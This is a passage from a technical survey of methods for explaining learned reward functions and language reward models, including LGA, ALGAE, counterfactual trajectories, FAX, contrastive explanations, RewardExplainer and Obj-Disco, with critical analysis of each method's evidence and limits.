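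*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced LGA, a method that builds such descriptions in three steps. LGA first turns the robot's view into a list of named objects and their positions. A language model then reads the user's instruction, such as "bring me a fruit", and picks the objects relevant to it. Finally, a program blanks out everything else in the image, and the robot learns the task from what remains.

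The main experiments used a simulated table with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. GPT-4 selected features by answering yes or no for each candidate. Eighteen people also selected features, once from scratch and once by correcting GPT-4's answers. Over 13 scenarios, robots that learned from GPT-4's selections did about as well as robots that learned from people's, and people took far less time when they corrected GPT-4's answers than when they started from scratch.

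LGA's simulation results are good evidence that a language model can choose relevant features from a list, but weaker evidence that it can name them, because the simulator supplied the correct label for every object. When Peng and colleagues moved to a real four-legged robot, which needed software to label what its cameras saw, most failures occurred because that software detected an object but described it poorly. LGA trains robots to imitate demonstrations and does not learn a reward function. It also assumes that people can put every relevant feature into words, though the paper notes that some, such as relative position, may be hard to express.

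The right list also depends on the person. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks a robot to throw away a can and prefers it to keep clear of electronics, but doesn't say so. LGA drops the drill and the laptop from the description because they have nothing to do with cans, and the robot learns to ignore them.

Their remedy is to look for two demonstrations that differ noticeably although LGA describes both scenes in the same way. The user might walk straight past a shirt on the floor but go around a drill. GPT-4 receives the instruction, a description of the two scenes and the fact that the behaviour changed. It then proposes hidden preferences and gives each a probability. If no preference is clearly more probable than the others, the program asks the user.

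The method's average success rate in simulation was higher than LGA's, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of nine scenarios, with five test scenes in each. Twelve participants found stating a preference much less effort than editing a list of features. After demonstrations that avoided a drill, the real robot also avoided a laptop.

The method produced "avoid electronics", which is close to a stated objective, from a contrast between two scenes. But GPT-4 received no description of what the user did in those scenes. It received only the information that something changed, and inferred what would make a person change course. This works for a drill on the floor because most people would avoid one for the same reason. If a user avoided the drill because it was red, GPT-4 would probably give the same explanation.

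### Building a reward from named features

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used contrasts to build a reward function. Their method, ALGAE, learns a weighted sum w·φ and starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. It assumes that people choose a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | w) ∝ exp(w·φ(τ))

where φ(τ) is the feature values added up over the trajectory. A person is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to choose a given trajectory as one that scores a point less. The method repeats four steps:

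1. Find the weights that make the human demonstrations most probable.
2. Compute the trajectory that scores highest under those weights.
3. Compare it with a demonstration, and stop if the two are close enough. Otherwise, give both to GPT-4o with a description of the task and ask which missing feature best explains the difference.
4. Have GPT-4o write code that calculates this feature, add the feature to the list and return to step 1.

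Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table. If distance to the goal is the only feature in its reward, the best trajectory may pass over a laptop. The person's demonstration goes around the laptop, so GPT-4o can name distance to the laptop as the missing feature. The resulting reward is a short list of named features with weights, which a simple template could turn into sentences.

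The table shows how well the arm did when its goal moved after training. A score of 1 matches the best possible trajectory under the person's true reward, and 0 matches the worst.

| What the person cares about | ALGAE | All features proposed at once, without a contrast | Reward learned from the raw state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Keep the cup close to the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
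| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Keep the cup away from the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The contrast clearly helped, since the second column used the same kind of language model without a contrast. The advantage was much smaller when the person beside the table moved instead of the goal (0.53 versus 0.50). In three simple mazes, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

The simulated tests also gave ALGAE help that a real user could not provide. In step 3, the program compared the two trajectories on the true features that ALGAE was supposed to discover. Peng and colleagues say that a person would ideally make this judgement. Step 4 has another risk because the name and the code are separate outputs. If GPT-4o writes "distance to the laptop" but its code measures the distance to the laptop's left edge, the explanation will be slightly wrong even if the weights fit well.

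ALGAE also replaces the reward network with a reward that people can read, rather than explaining an already trained network. This is attractive for a robot arm with a few relevant features, but it offers little to someone who has to decide whether an existing network is safe to use.

Three later methods apply language to the list of features in other ways. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model infers from the instruction which parts of the state are relevant. Training then penalises the reward network if its output changes when only the irrelevant parts change. This makes a sentence such as "the reward does not depend on the colour of the cup" more likely to be true, which attributions from a few states could not establish. The method relies on the language model to pick the right parts. If it marked stray dogs as irrelevant, training would teach the car to ignore them.

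Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, generate sentences about what a robot has not been able to learn. They give each feature a number βᵢ for how consistently the demonstrator attended to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ))

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations. If a robot's distance from a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it (wᵢ near 0) or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (βᵢ near 0). More of the same data cannot distinguish these explanations. The program finds features that vary more than expected if the demonstrator had been paying attention to them. It then fills in a fixed template, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that take this feature into account. These targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests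 or further demonstrations without a request.

A template has an advantage over free writing because only the name of the feature changes, so the sentence can't include an invented reason. This template also reports a gap in the data, which is what the car's tester needed to know about dogs. But Merker and colleagues use a language model to estimate which features are likely to matter, so the program is less likely to ask about a feature that seems irrelevant to the task.

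In the most recent of the three, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people correct the list in ordinary language. A language model turns each correction into an operation that adds a missing feature, generalises one that is too specific, or masks an irrelevant one. For the car, a tester could add "dog alone", generalise "dog" to "animal", or mask "leaves".

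### When the reward depends on something without a name

A reward network that reads images or text can depend on a feature that nobody has named. An explainer can only write about the features it has names for, so it will tend to attribute the unnamed feature's effect to a named feature that often occurs with it.

In the route-planning task of Mahmud and colleagues, roads with good phone reception tend to have bad accident records. As a made-up example, suppose the learned reward is −1 for a road with a bad accident record and 0 for any other road, and the list of features includes phone reception but not accident records. Of ten roads, five have good reception, and four of these have bad accident records. One of the other five has a bad record. The average reward is −0.8 for good reception and −0.2 for poor reception, so the best-fitting weight for good reception is −0.6. An explainer would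 write, "The reward penalises roads with good phone reception." This sentence helps predict the rewards of these ten roads, but it is false as a description of what the reward computes.

One check is to change a road's reception and leave its accident record alone. The score stays the same, so the sentence is false, but this doesn't show which feature name is missing. Another check is to measure how much of the variation in the scores the named features account for. Here they account for 36%, so something important is missing. An explainer should report that figure along with its sentence. This second check fails if good reception and bad accident records always occur together, because reception then predicts every score perfectly even though the sentence is still false.

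### Contrasting two trajectories

An attribution describes one state, but the reward for a sequence of actions may be easier to understand by comparing two sequences. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* shows part of a trained agent's trajectory, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward per step for each. In its opening example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. The program creates the alternative by taking actions in the simulator, so every state in that trajectory can occur, unlike the partly blurred screens used to make an occlusion map.

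There are very many possible alternatives, and most would teach a reader little. The method scores each pair of trajectories on six criteria.

| Criterion | What gets a high score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier explanations |
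| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward compared with the original, since a trained policy is more likely to produce it |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The program scales each criterion from 0 to 1 and adds them up with adjustable weights. The criteria conflict. For example, validity conflicts with sparsity and proximity because longer and less similar trajectories tend to have a larger difference in reward.

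The better of two search methods adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which programs also use to choose moves in board games. It starts from each state of the original trajectory in turn. It tries an action, completes the alternative with random actions, scores the pair on the six criteria and uses the score to decide which branch to explore next. The simpler method departs from the original for three steps and then follows the trained policy. Tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation and the simpler method about 5.

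The researchers tested the explanations in a grid representing a burning building. The true reward is 10 for each person the agent rescues and 1 for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. A neural network learned a reward function from 1,000 expert trajectories. Instead of using human readers, the researchers trained a second neural network, the proxy-human model, on 800 explanations. It learned to predict the average reward from 46 hand-written features of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the extinguisher.

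The proxy learned most from the tree-search explanations and least from randomly generated ones. But on new trajectories, the correlation between its predictions and the target reward was at most 0.60, or 36% of the variation. The researchers suggest several reasons, including too few examples and information missing from the 46 features. They also found that the target reward was noisy, often giving different scores to situations that looked alike. If this noise was the main reason for the low correlation, no short description of the reward would be very accurate.

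The test covers one learned reward in one small environment, and the neural network used as a proxy for a person may not learn from the same things a person would. Giving more weight to short trajectories did not generally help the proxy, but a person can keep track of only a few differences at once and might need short trajectories more than anything else on the list.

### Putting a contrast into words

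The 46 features already have names, although the researchers used them only to train the proxy. An explainer could calculate them for both trajectories, keep the ones that differ, and describe those along with the difference in reward.

Suppose the agent starts between a trapped person and the fire extinguisher. In the original trajectory it spends two steps on the extinguisher, with an average reward of 1. In the alternative it spends the two steps rescuing the person, with an average reward of 5. These numbers are made up, but they support the following sentence:

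"From this position, rescuing the person earned 4 more per step, on average, than using the extinguisher for the same two steps."

One contrast can't establish the shorter, more interesting sentence "The reward puts human life before fighting the fire," though it may be true. The extinguisher stands in a corner of the grid, so the original trajectory also has more steps next to a wall, and the learned reward could be penalising walls. Testing this would require another alternative in which the agent stands by a different wall and rescues nobody. If that alternative also scores 1, the extinguisher probably had no effect on the score.

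A contrast supports a statement about only the two trajectories it compares, so an explainer needs several contrasts that vary different features before it can write a general statement. The proximity criterion helps because fewer features change at once in each contrast.

### Testing the claims before writing the explanation

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models turn attributions and similar evidence into explanations. The explanations were of agents' decisions rather than reward functions, but the writing step is much the same. They argue that earlier systems of this kind largely put the output of explanation tools into words as if it were reliable.

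One study trained three agents to play Crafter, a survival game. One agent earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for collecting items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. The explainer, Qwen3-32B, received a description of the game state, the agent's action and the relative values the agent gave to its top actions. Depending on the method, it could also use four tools. These calculated approximate Shapley values, summarised the most important moments of the game, searched for changes to the state that would alter the agent's action, and let the explainer edit the state and see what the agent would do.

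To score an explanation, the language model derived five predictions from it, such as what the agent would do if it had no wood. The researchers then ran the agent on states edited to match the condition in each prediction. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that came true, averaged over 41 questions and three runs.

| How the explanation was produced | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
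| Tool outputs shown without a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no verification | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, then told to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with each uncertain claim tested on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Access to the tools barely improved the explanations, and nobody could have identified the better ones by their style. The larger improvement came from a procedure the researchers call FAX. The explainer splits its draft into separate claims and marks those that rest on attributions or on its general knowledge. It plans up to three tests for each marked claim, using only the two tools that run the agent, and then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. For example, if the draft says that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the explainer can remove the iron from the scene.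 The claim fails if the agent still makes the pickaxe.

Drafts revised by testing their claims scored 0.22 higher than the same drafts revised by reflecting on the claims (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). Reflection changed the score by only 0.002, so rewriting alone did not produce the gain. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, and it suggests that language models can't either.

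These scores do not measure how often the explainer's reasons were made up or backwards. An explanation that is true but vague can also lead to wrong predictions, and one that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests. Even with verification, more than half of the predictions failed. No people took part, and the same model served as explainer and evaluator. With a smaller model from the same family as evaluator, scores were lower, but FAX still ranked first. Verification increased token use from about 14,900 to 38,700 per question.

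Testing should be easier for a reward function than for an agent. An edit to the game may bring the agent closer to switching actions without changing the action it takes, whereas a reward function returns a number that can show small effects. The tests still require knowing which edits are possible and what each one changes.

Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of classifiers trained on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where chance was 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly above FAX at 0.70, apparently because it had enough information about diabetes to predict what a sensible classifier would do. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71, while the model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. They treat this second test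 only as a diagnostic, because the effect varied between datasets and retraining can change a classifier in other ways.

An explainer of reward functions can take the same shortcut. "The reward favours rescuing people" is a safe guess for a reward learned from rescuers, and it would score well in any test where the learned reward was the intended one.

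## Explaining one preference of a reward model

One answer to a question may be more accurate than another, and also longer, politer and better laid out. If a language reward model scores it higher, a reader can't tell from the scores which of these differences caused the preference. Two methods look for the cause by rewriting the answers and scoring them again. Contrastive explanations use a preset list of attributes, while RewardExplainer trains a language model to propose its own reasons.

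### Changes that flip the preference

Jiang and colleagues presented contrastive explanations at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The method starts with a prompt and two responses that the reward model has scored. A language model rewrites the higher-scored response to make it worse in one respect, and the reward model scores the new version. If the new version scores below the other response, the preference has flipped, and the changed attribute probably mattered. If the order stays the same, the rewrite is a "semifactual", which shows that the preference holds despite the change. The method also improves the lower-scored response to see whether it overtakes the higher-scored one.

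In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the higher-scoring answer vague lowered its reward, but it still scored above the other answer. The preference reversed when the answer was changed to encourage cheating.

The rewrites are based on 15 attributes: helpfulness, informativeness, correctness, relevance, clarity, coherence, complexity, verbosity, engagement, assertiveness, neutrality, harmlessness, appropriateness (mainly style and politeness), sensitivity (whether the response involves private or personal information) and "avoid-to-answer" (whether the response avoids answering the question). To make the list, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o what might have caused the preferences in their test data, grouped similar answers and compared them with the attributes in existing datasets.

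GPT-4o also does the rewriting. It first picks out the words in a response that relate to each attribute, then writes one new version per attribute, changing mainly those words. This restriction helps because we can't tell which attribute was important if every rewrite flips the preference. On one dataset, both responses had at least one rewrite that didn't flip the preference in 74% of comparisons with the restriction, but in only 13% without it.

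The main experiments used three open reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion, all small by current standards. The method found flips from both sides for 69% of comparisons in a dataset about harmlessness, 80% in one about helpfulness and 33% in HelpSteer2, where the responses are much longer. Two baselines that rewrote responses without attributes did so for at most 26%. They often made the better response worse, but they rarely improved the worse one enough to overtake it.

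### Two reward models that agree for different reasons

These explanations are useful for comparing reward models that make the same choice. In one example, a user asks about a phone number, and two reward models, v1 and v2, scored a response that protected the owner's privacy above one that tried to find out about the owner. GPT-4o then made the preferred response worse on different attributes. The preference of v1 flipped for appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness and informativeness, while that of v2 flipped only for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference has a more trustworthy basis, and that v1 fails to capture the privacy concern and gives more weight to manner and helpfulness.

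The flips support only part of this conclusion. Changing sensitivity, the attribute that covers private information, also flipped v1's preference. The number of flips also depends on how far apart the two original scores were. A two-point drop in the preferred response's score flips the preference if the gap was one point, but not if it was three. So v1 may give more weight to manner, or it may have scored the two responses closer together.

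A single explanation can also suggest a fault to test more widely. When GPT-4o made responses less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?", and some reward models raised the score. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs. The three small reward models scored the ruder version higher in 51% to 75% of them. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters, both ranked high on a leaderboard at the time, did so in 30% and 15%. A reader could see from the rewritten text that the problem was swearing, which the label "appropriateness" would not have shown.

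### Training an explainer on the reward model's reactions

Contrastive explanations start again with every new comparison. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use the results of rewriting to train a reusable explainer. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check or repeat its results. The training works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, the teacher, reads 4,825 prompts, each with two responses, and is told which response the target reward model scored higher. It writes candidate reasons for the difference. Each reason must name one behaviour that a small edit could add or remove, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".
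2. A smaller language model, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, learns to imitate the teacher's reasons. This model is the explainer.
3. The explainer writes four sets of reasons for each of 4,000 response pairs, with enough randomness that the sets differ. The procedure then removes duplicates.
4. A language model checks that each behaviour is present in the higher-scored response and absent or weaker in the lower-scored one, and marks the phrases to edit. It drops reasons that don't separate the two responses.
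5. GPT-5.4-mini adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The target reward model scores both new versions.
6. Reasons that move the reward as expected in both directions become the preferred answer in a training example. An equal number of the other candidates become the rejected answer.
7. The explainer trains on these examples and learns to write reasons like the preferred ones.

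Steps 5 and 6 contain the add-and-remove test. Let r be the target reward, H the higher-scored response, L the lower-scored one and m the behaviour named in the reason. The reason passes if

r(L with m added) − r(L) > 0 and r(H with m removed) − r(H) < 0

This example and its scores are invented. A user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response H scores 3.2: "Great question! Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water after ten minutes." Response L scores 1.4: "Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water." The explainer proposes three reasons for the higher score.

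| Candidate reason | Added to L | Removed from H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the user's question | 1.4 → 2.3 | 3.2 → 2.5 | Pass |
| Recommends salt | 1.4 → 2.0 | 3.2 → 3.3 | Fail |
| Gives a waiting time | 1.4 → 1.3 | 3.2 → 3.0 | Fail |

Most people would probably have guessed that the reason was the salt. The training example has "praises the user's question" as the preferred answer and one of the other two reasons as the rejected answer, and nobody has to judge which reason sounds best.

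### Direct preference optimization

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It relies on a mathematical result about a policy π that maximises a reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a starting model π_ref. For the best such policy, the reward of an answer y to an input x must equal

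β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the second term cancels. What remains is a loss that a program can compute directly from the probabilities that the two language models give to the answers:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(M⁺ | x) / π_ref(M⁺ | x)) − log(π(M⁻ | x) / π_ref(M⁻ | x))])

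Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), x is the prompt with its two responses, M⁺ is the preferred set of reasons and M⁻ is the rejected set. At the start, π and π_ref are the same model, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes M⁺ 20 times as probable and M⁻ half as probable, the loss falls to 0.53 with β = 0.1, the value He and colleagues use. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reasons relative to the rejected ones, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

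Only the explainer changes during this training. The target reward model stays fixed and never scores an explanation, only the rewritten responses.

### What the two edits can establish

A reason can pass the add-and-remove test even if neither edit changes which response scores higher. In one example from He and colleagues, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the candidate reason is that the better response answers directly before giving more context. Adding a direct answer to the lower-scored response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the direct answer later in the other response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75, so the reason passes. Neither edit comes close to reversing the preference, so both would count as semifactuals in contrastive explanations, and the attribute would be considered less relevant.

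The same example shows why two edits are better than one. The lower-scored response was muddled about whether cattle have wings, and the edit added the sentence "No—cattle cannot fly". The gain of 2.7 points may therefore come from the clearer answer and not from its position. The edit to the other response kept the fact and changed mainly where it appeared, so it is better evidence about position. (Rewriting models also make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, rewrite each response twice to cancel these out, but they measure an attribute's average effect over many responses and don't explain single preferences.)

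A reason can also fail the test and still be partly true. In the self-driving car example, the higher-scored case could have a person and a dog in the road, and the lower-scored case an empty road. The candidate reason is "there is a dog in the road".

| Edit | Both together: hd | Either: h + d − hd |
|---|---|---|
| Add a dog to the empty road | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Remove the dog and leave the person | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

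The dog affects both rewards, but each reward responds to only one of the edits, so the reason fails for both. The rewards can be told apart by looking at the two results separately, but not by their Shapley values of ½. RewardExplainer loses this information because it can group a reason that passes one edit with reasons that fail both, among the rejected answers.

### How often the reasons passed

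He and colleagues tested their explainers on 300 response pairs that had not appeared in training, with three reasons for each pair. A different language model, GPT-5-mini, did the rewriting. They also measured preference prediction, in which a language model is given one reason and the two responses in random order, and picks the response that should score higher if that reason were the only criterion. The table gives the results for the target reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

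| Source of the reasons | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered it | Both | Preference predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B before feedback training | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after feedback training | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Feedback from the target reward clearly improved the reasons. A model with 4 billion parameters outperformed its teacher, and larger explainers did no better on this reward model. But even in this case, the study's best result, more than half of the stated reasons failed the two-way test. For the other two reward models, the trained explainers' pass rates were 38.0% to 41.4% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B) and 42.9% to 45.3% (RM-Mistral-7B). The gain from feedback also varied. For RM-Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B's pass rate rose only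 from 38.0% to 42.9%, though two more training runs gave similar results and the model's lead over GPT-4o was statistically significant each time.

Some failures are worse than others. The last row of the table implies that 27% of the reasons passed exactly one of the two edits, as in the dog example, and about 25% passed neither. This explainer's rates correspond to whole numbers of reasons out of the full 900 (436 passed both edits), so reasons that allowed no suitable edit probably count as failures.

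If every edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would still pass both ways. The test also has no minimum size for a change, so one published example counted as a success even though removing the behaviour lowered the reward by only 0.31, from 4.63 to 4.31. A 48.4% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that 48.4% of the reasons identify a major cause of the preference.

The explainer knows which response scored higher, so it can do well on preference prediction by naming any visible difference that points to that response. In the invented example, "recommends salt" predicts the preference perfectly but fails the two-way test. The rise from 73.6% to 91.6% therefore shows that training produced reasons that point more clearly towards the higher-scored response, but not that the reward depends on those reasons.

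Two of the comparisons are also less fair than they look. To represent contrastive explanations, He and colleagues had GPT-4o pick three of the preset attributes for each pair. Jiang and colleagues' method instead tries all 15 and reports which ones flip the preference, so the 21.1% partly measures how well GPT-4o guesses. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and although He and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.5 for other steps, they don't report how well it explains preferences without training.

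### Preset attributes and open-ended reasons

A preset list can miss whatever its makers didn't think of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. None of the 15 attributes would lead a rewriter to try that. Their program looks for general tendencies, not the reason behind one preference. It has a language model propose attributes, tests them with small rewrites, and then has the model vary the most promising ones. It found the triple spaces by luck, after a typo in one sampled response led it to test spelling mistakes, then doubled words and then extra spacing.

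Broad attributes also give a reader little to act on. In one example, two responses tried to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. Both were wrong, and the reward model scored the one that answered 24 above the one that answered 4. RewardExplainer attributed this preference to the higher-scored response's step-by-step explanation. Removing the steps lowered that response's score from 4.81 to 1.23, below the other's 2.39, so this reason also passes the stricter flip test. The explanation shows a developer that the reward model can score a response much higher for showing its steps, even when they lead to a wrong answer. An explanation that cited only "clarity" or "informativeness" would have made this much harder to notice.

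But an open-ended explainer can miss something that an explainer with a list would always check. In another published pair, the question is how many legs a MacBook has. The lower-scored response says that it typically has four, and the higher-scored one says that a laptop has none. RewardExplainer's three reasons are that the better response explains what the object is, clears up a possible misunderstanding and describes the object's physical structure. All three pass both edits, but none of them is that the lower-scored answer is false. Contrastive explanations would have tested correctness.

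The three reasons also overlap. Adding each one separately to the lower-scored response raises its reward by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points. These gains total 12.8 points, almost twice the original gap of 6.7, so a reader can't treat them as separate shares of the difference.

The instructions also affect how open-ended the reasons are. The prompt for RewardExplainer's teacher mentions shortcuts such as unnecessary length, formatting and confident wording, so it steers the explainer towards faults that researchers already know about. Wang and colleagues did not tell their language model that it was looking for biases, because they wanted to avoid a list of familiar ones. However, a fixed list of attributes let Jiang and colleagues show the same rewrites to all three reward models and compare the results for each attribute. Open-ended reasons are harder to compare because they change from one pair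 to the next.

A contrastive explanation takes 32 calls to a language model: for each of the two responses, one call to find the relevant words and 15 to rewrite them. The reward model then has to score the 30 new responses. RewardExplainer must be trained first, but then it writes its reasons in a single pass of a small model. Running the add-and-remove test on three reasons takes six rewrites and a few calls to find the phrases to edit, which is still far fewer than 32 calls. Since more than half of the reasons fail the test, it seems well worth running for any preference that matters.

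Training the explainer takes the most resources, mainly because of the rewriting. The computing is modest, at about three and a half hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-4B, but if each of the four sets contains three reasons, as in the test, the 4,000 training pairs can produce up to 48,000 candidates and 96,000 rewrites. Contrastive explanations would need that many rewrites for 3,200 comparisons. RewardExplainer therefore makes much more sense for explaining thousands of preferences of the same reward model than for explaining a dozen puzzling cases.

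A new reward model also needs new training examples. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this point about language models that explain their own decisions. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model, so preferred and rejected explanations can't be reused for another model or even for a later stage of training. The problem is probably milder for RewardExplainer, since the target reward stays fixed while the explainer learns. A developer who updates the reward model could keep the rewritten responses and only rescore them, as long as the new version ranks the original pairs the same way.

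## Summarising a whole reward as a list of objectives

Someone deciding whether to train on a reward model needs to know what it favours in general, but the reason for one preference may not apply to others. One can collect many reasons and look for repeats, as He and colleagues did when they pooled the reasons for 50 response pairs into six candidate biases. But repetition doesn't show how much each reason matters, or how much of the reward the reasons leave unexplained. To measure either, a method has to compare the whole list with the reward model's scores.

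Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin presented such a method, Obj-Disco, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their paper, *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describes how to turn a reward into a few stated objectives, each with a weight. One of the lists, for a reward model meant to make a chatbot helpful, was:

- "Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses" (0.35)
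- "Increase response length and verbosity" (0.27)
- "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08)

### Approximating the reward

In Obj-Disco, an objective is a short phrase together with a way of scoring any response against it. An LLM judge, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads the phrase, a scoring guide and some example responses, and then marks the response from 1 to 10. The mathematics treats these marks as numbers between 0 and 1. If r(x, y) is the target reward for response y to prompt x, and r₁ to r_k are the scores for k objectives, the approximation is

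r(x, y) ≈ w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)

The user chooses k. The weights cannot be negative, so a penalised behaviour has to appear in the list as its opposite, as in "reduce repetitive text". Chen and colleagues also tried two more flexible formulas, including a small neural network, and got similar results. They kept the weighted sum because it is easier to read. The sum can still describe features that interact, as the person and the dog do for the self-driving car, if one of the phrases describes the combination.

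The residual is the part of the reward that the list does not explain, r(x, y) minus the weighted sum. Obj-Disco measures the error of the whole list as the root mean square of the residuals over many responses. Nobody can try every possible list of phrases, so Obj-Disco builds the list greedily, adding the phrase that lowers the error most in each round. This approach comes from matching pursuit, a 1993 technique for approximating a signal with a few simple components.

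### Two rounds on a small example

Suppose a user asks, "Bulls charge at red because they hate the colour, right?" There are four possible responses, and the made-up target reward gives a response 6 points for detail and 1 point for agreeing with the user's mistaken belief.

| Response | Detail | Agreement | Reward | Residual, agreement only | Residual, detail only | Residual, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
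| A: long, agrees | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: long, corrects | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C: short, agrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| D: short, corrects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | | | | 3.67 | 0.61 | 0 |

The list starts empty, so at first the whole reward is unexplained. In round 1 the program tries each candidate objective alone. The best weight for an objective with scores of 0 and 1 is the average reward of the responses that score 1. That gives detail a weight of (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5 and agreement a weight of (7 + 1) / 2 = 4. Detail leaves a much smaller error, so the program adds it to the list.

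In round 2 the largest residual belongs to response C, which earns a point although it contains no detail. A language model that is shown C and told that detail is already on the list has good reason to propose "agrees with the user's mistake". The program then fits both weights and gets 6 for detail and 1 for agreement, with no error left. The weight for detail was 6.5 in round 1 because it included part of the effect of agreement.

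### How Obj-Disco finds its candidates

Obj-Disco works with a policy that somebody has already trained on the target reward. It needs several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training, such as after 0, 125, 250, 375 and 500 steps. For each prompt, the checkpoints' responses in order show how the policy's behaviour changed. With the paper's usual settings, one round goes as follows:

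1. The program draws 100 random prompts, averages the squared residuals of each prompt's responses over the checkpoints, and keeps the 25 prompts that the current list explains worst.
2. GPT-4o-mini, the proposing model, reads the responses to three of these prompts at a time, along with the objectives already on the list. It proposes two new objectives for each group, each five to ten words long. That makes at most 18 candidates.
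3. The program adds each candidate to the list in turn, fits the weights on every checkpoint except the last, and measures the error on the last one. The candidate with the lowest error wins.
4. The winner joins the list if it passes two validity checks. Otherwise the program drops it and starts another round.

The first check is whether a person could apply the phrase. The program has GPT-4o-mini and a second model, GPT-4.1-nano, score 50 sampled responses on a scale from 0 to 1, then compares the average of their scores with the original scores. The phrase passes if the average gap is at most 0.15. But the original scores also come from GPT-4o-mini, so if that model repeats its own scores, the phrase can pass even when the two models differ by 0.3 on average.

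The second check is whether the policy's average score on the objective follows a predictable trend over training, such as a straight line (even a flat one) or a curve that levels off. The average squared prediction error can be at most 0.12, which allows a typical error of about 0.35. This is very lenient for an average between 0 and 1, so the check probably rejects few objectives.

The checkpoints help separate what the reward encouraged from what the policy did anyway. If the policy was equally polite before and after training, its politeness is little evidence about the reward. When Chen and colleagues used only the first and last checkpoints, the resulting lists often reproduced the reward's effects less well, and the objectives tended to resemble each other.

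Another drawback is that Obj-Disco needs checkpoints, so it can only run after a policy has been trained on the reward. Michaud and colleagues wanted to find a bad reward before that training. A developer could do a short trial run first, but outsiders usually can't access a commercial model's checkpoints.

### What a Model-Fit of 90% means

To test a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy with the weighted list as its reward. They then scored its responses with the target reward and calculated

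Model-Fit = average target reward of the policy trained on the list / average target reward of the policy trained on the target reward

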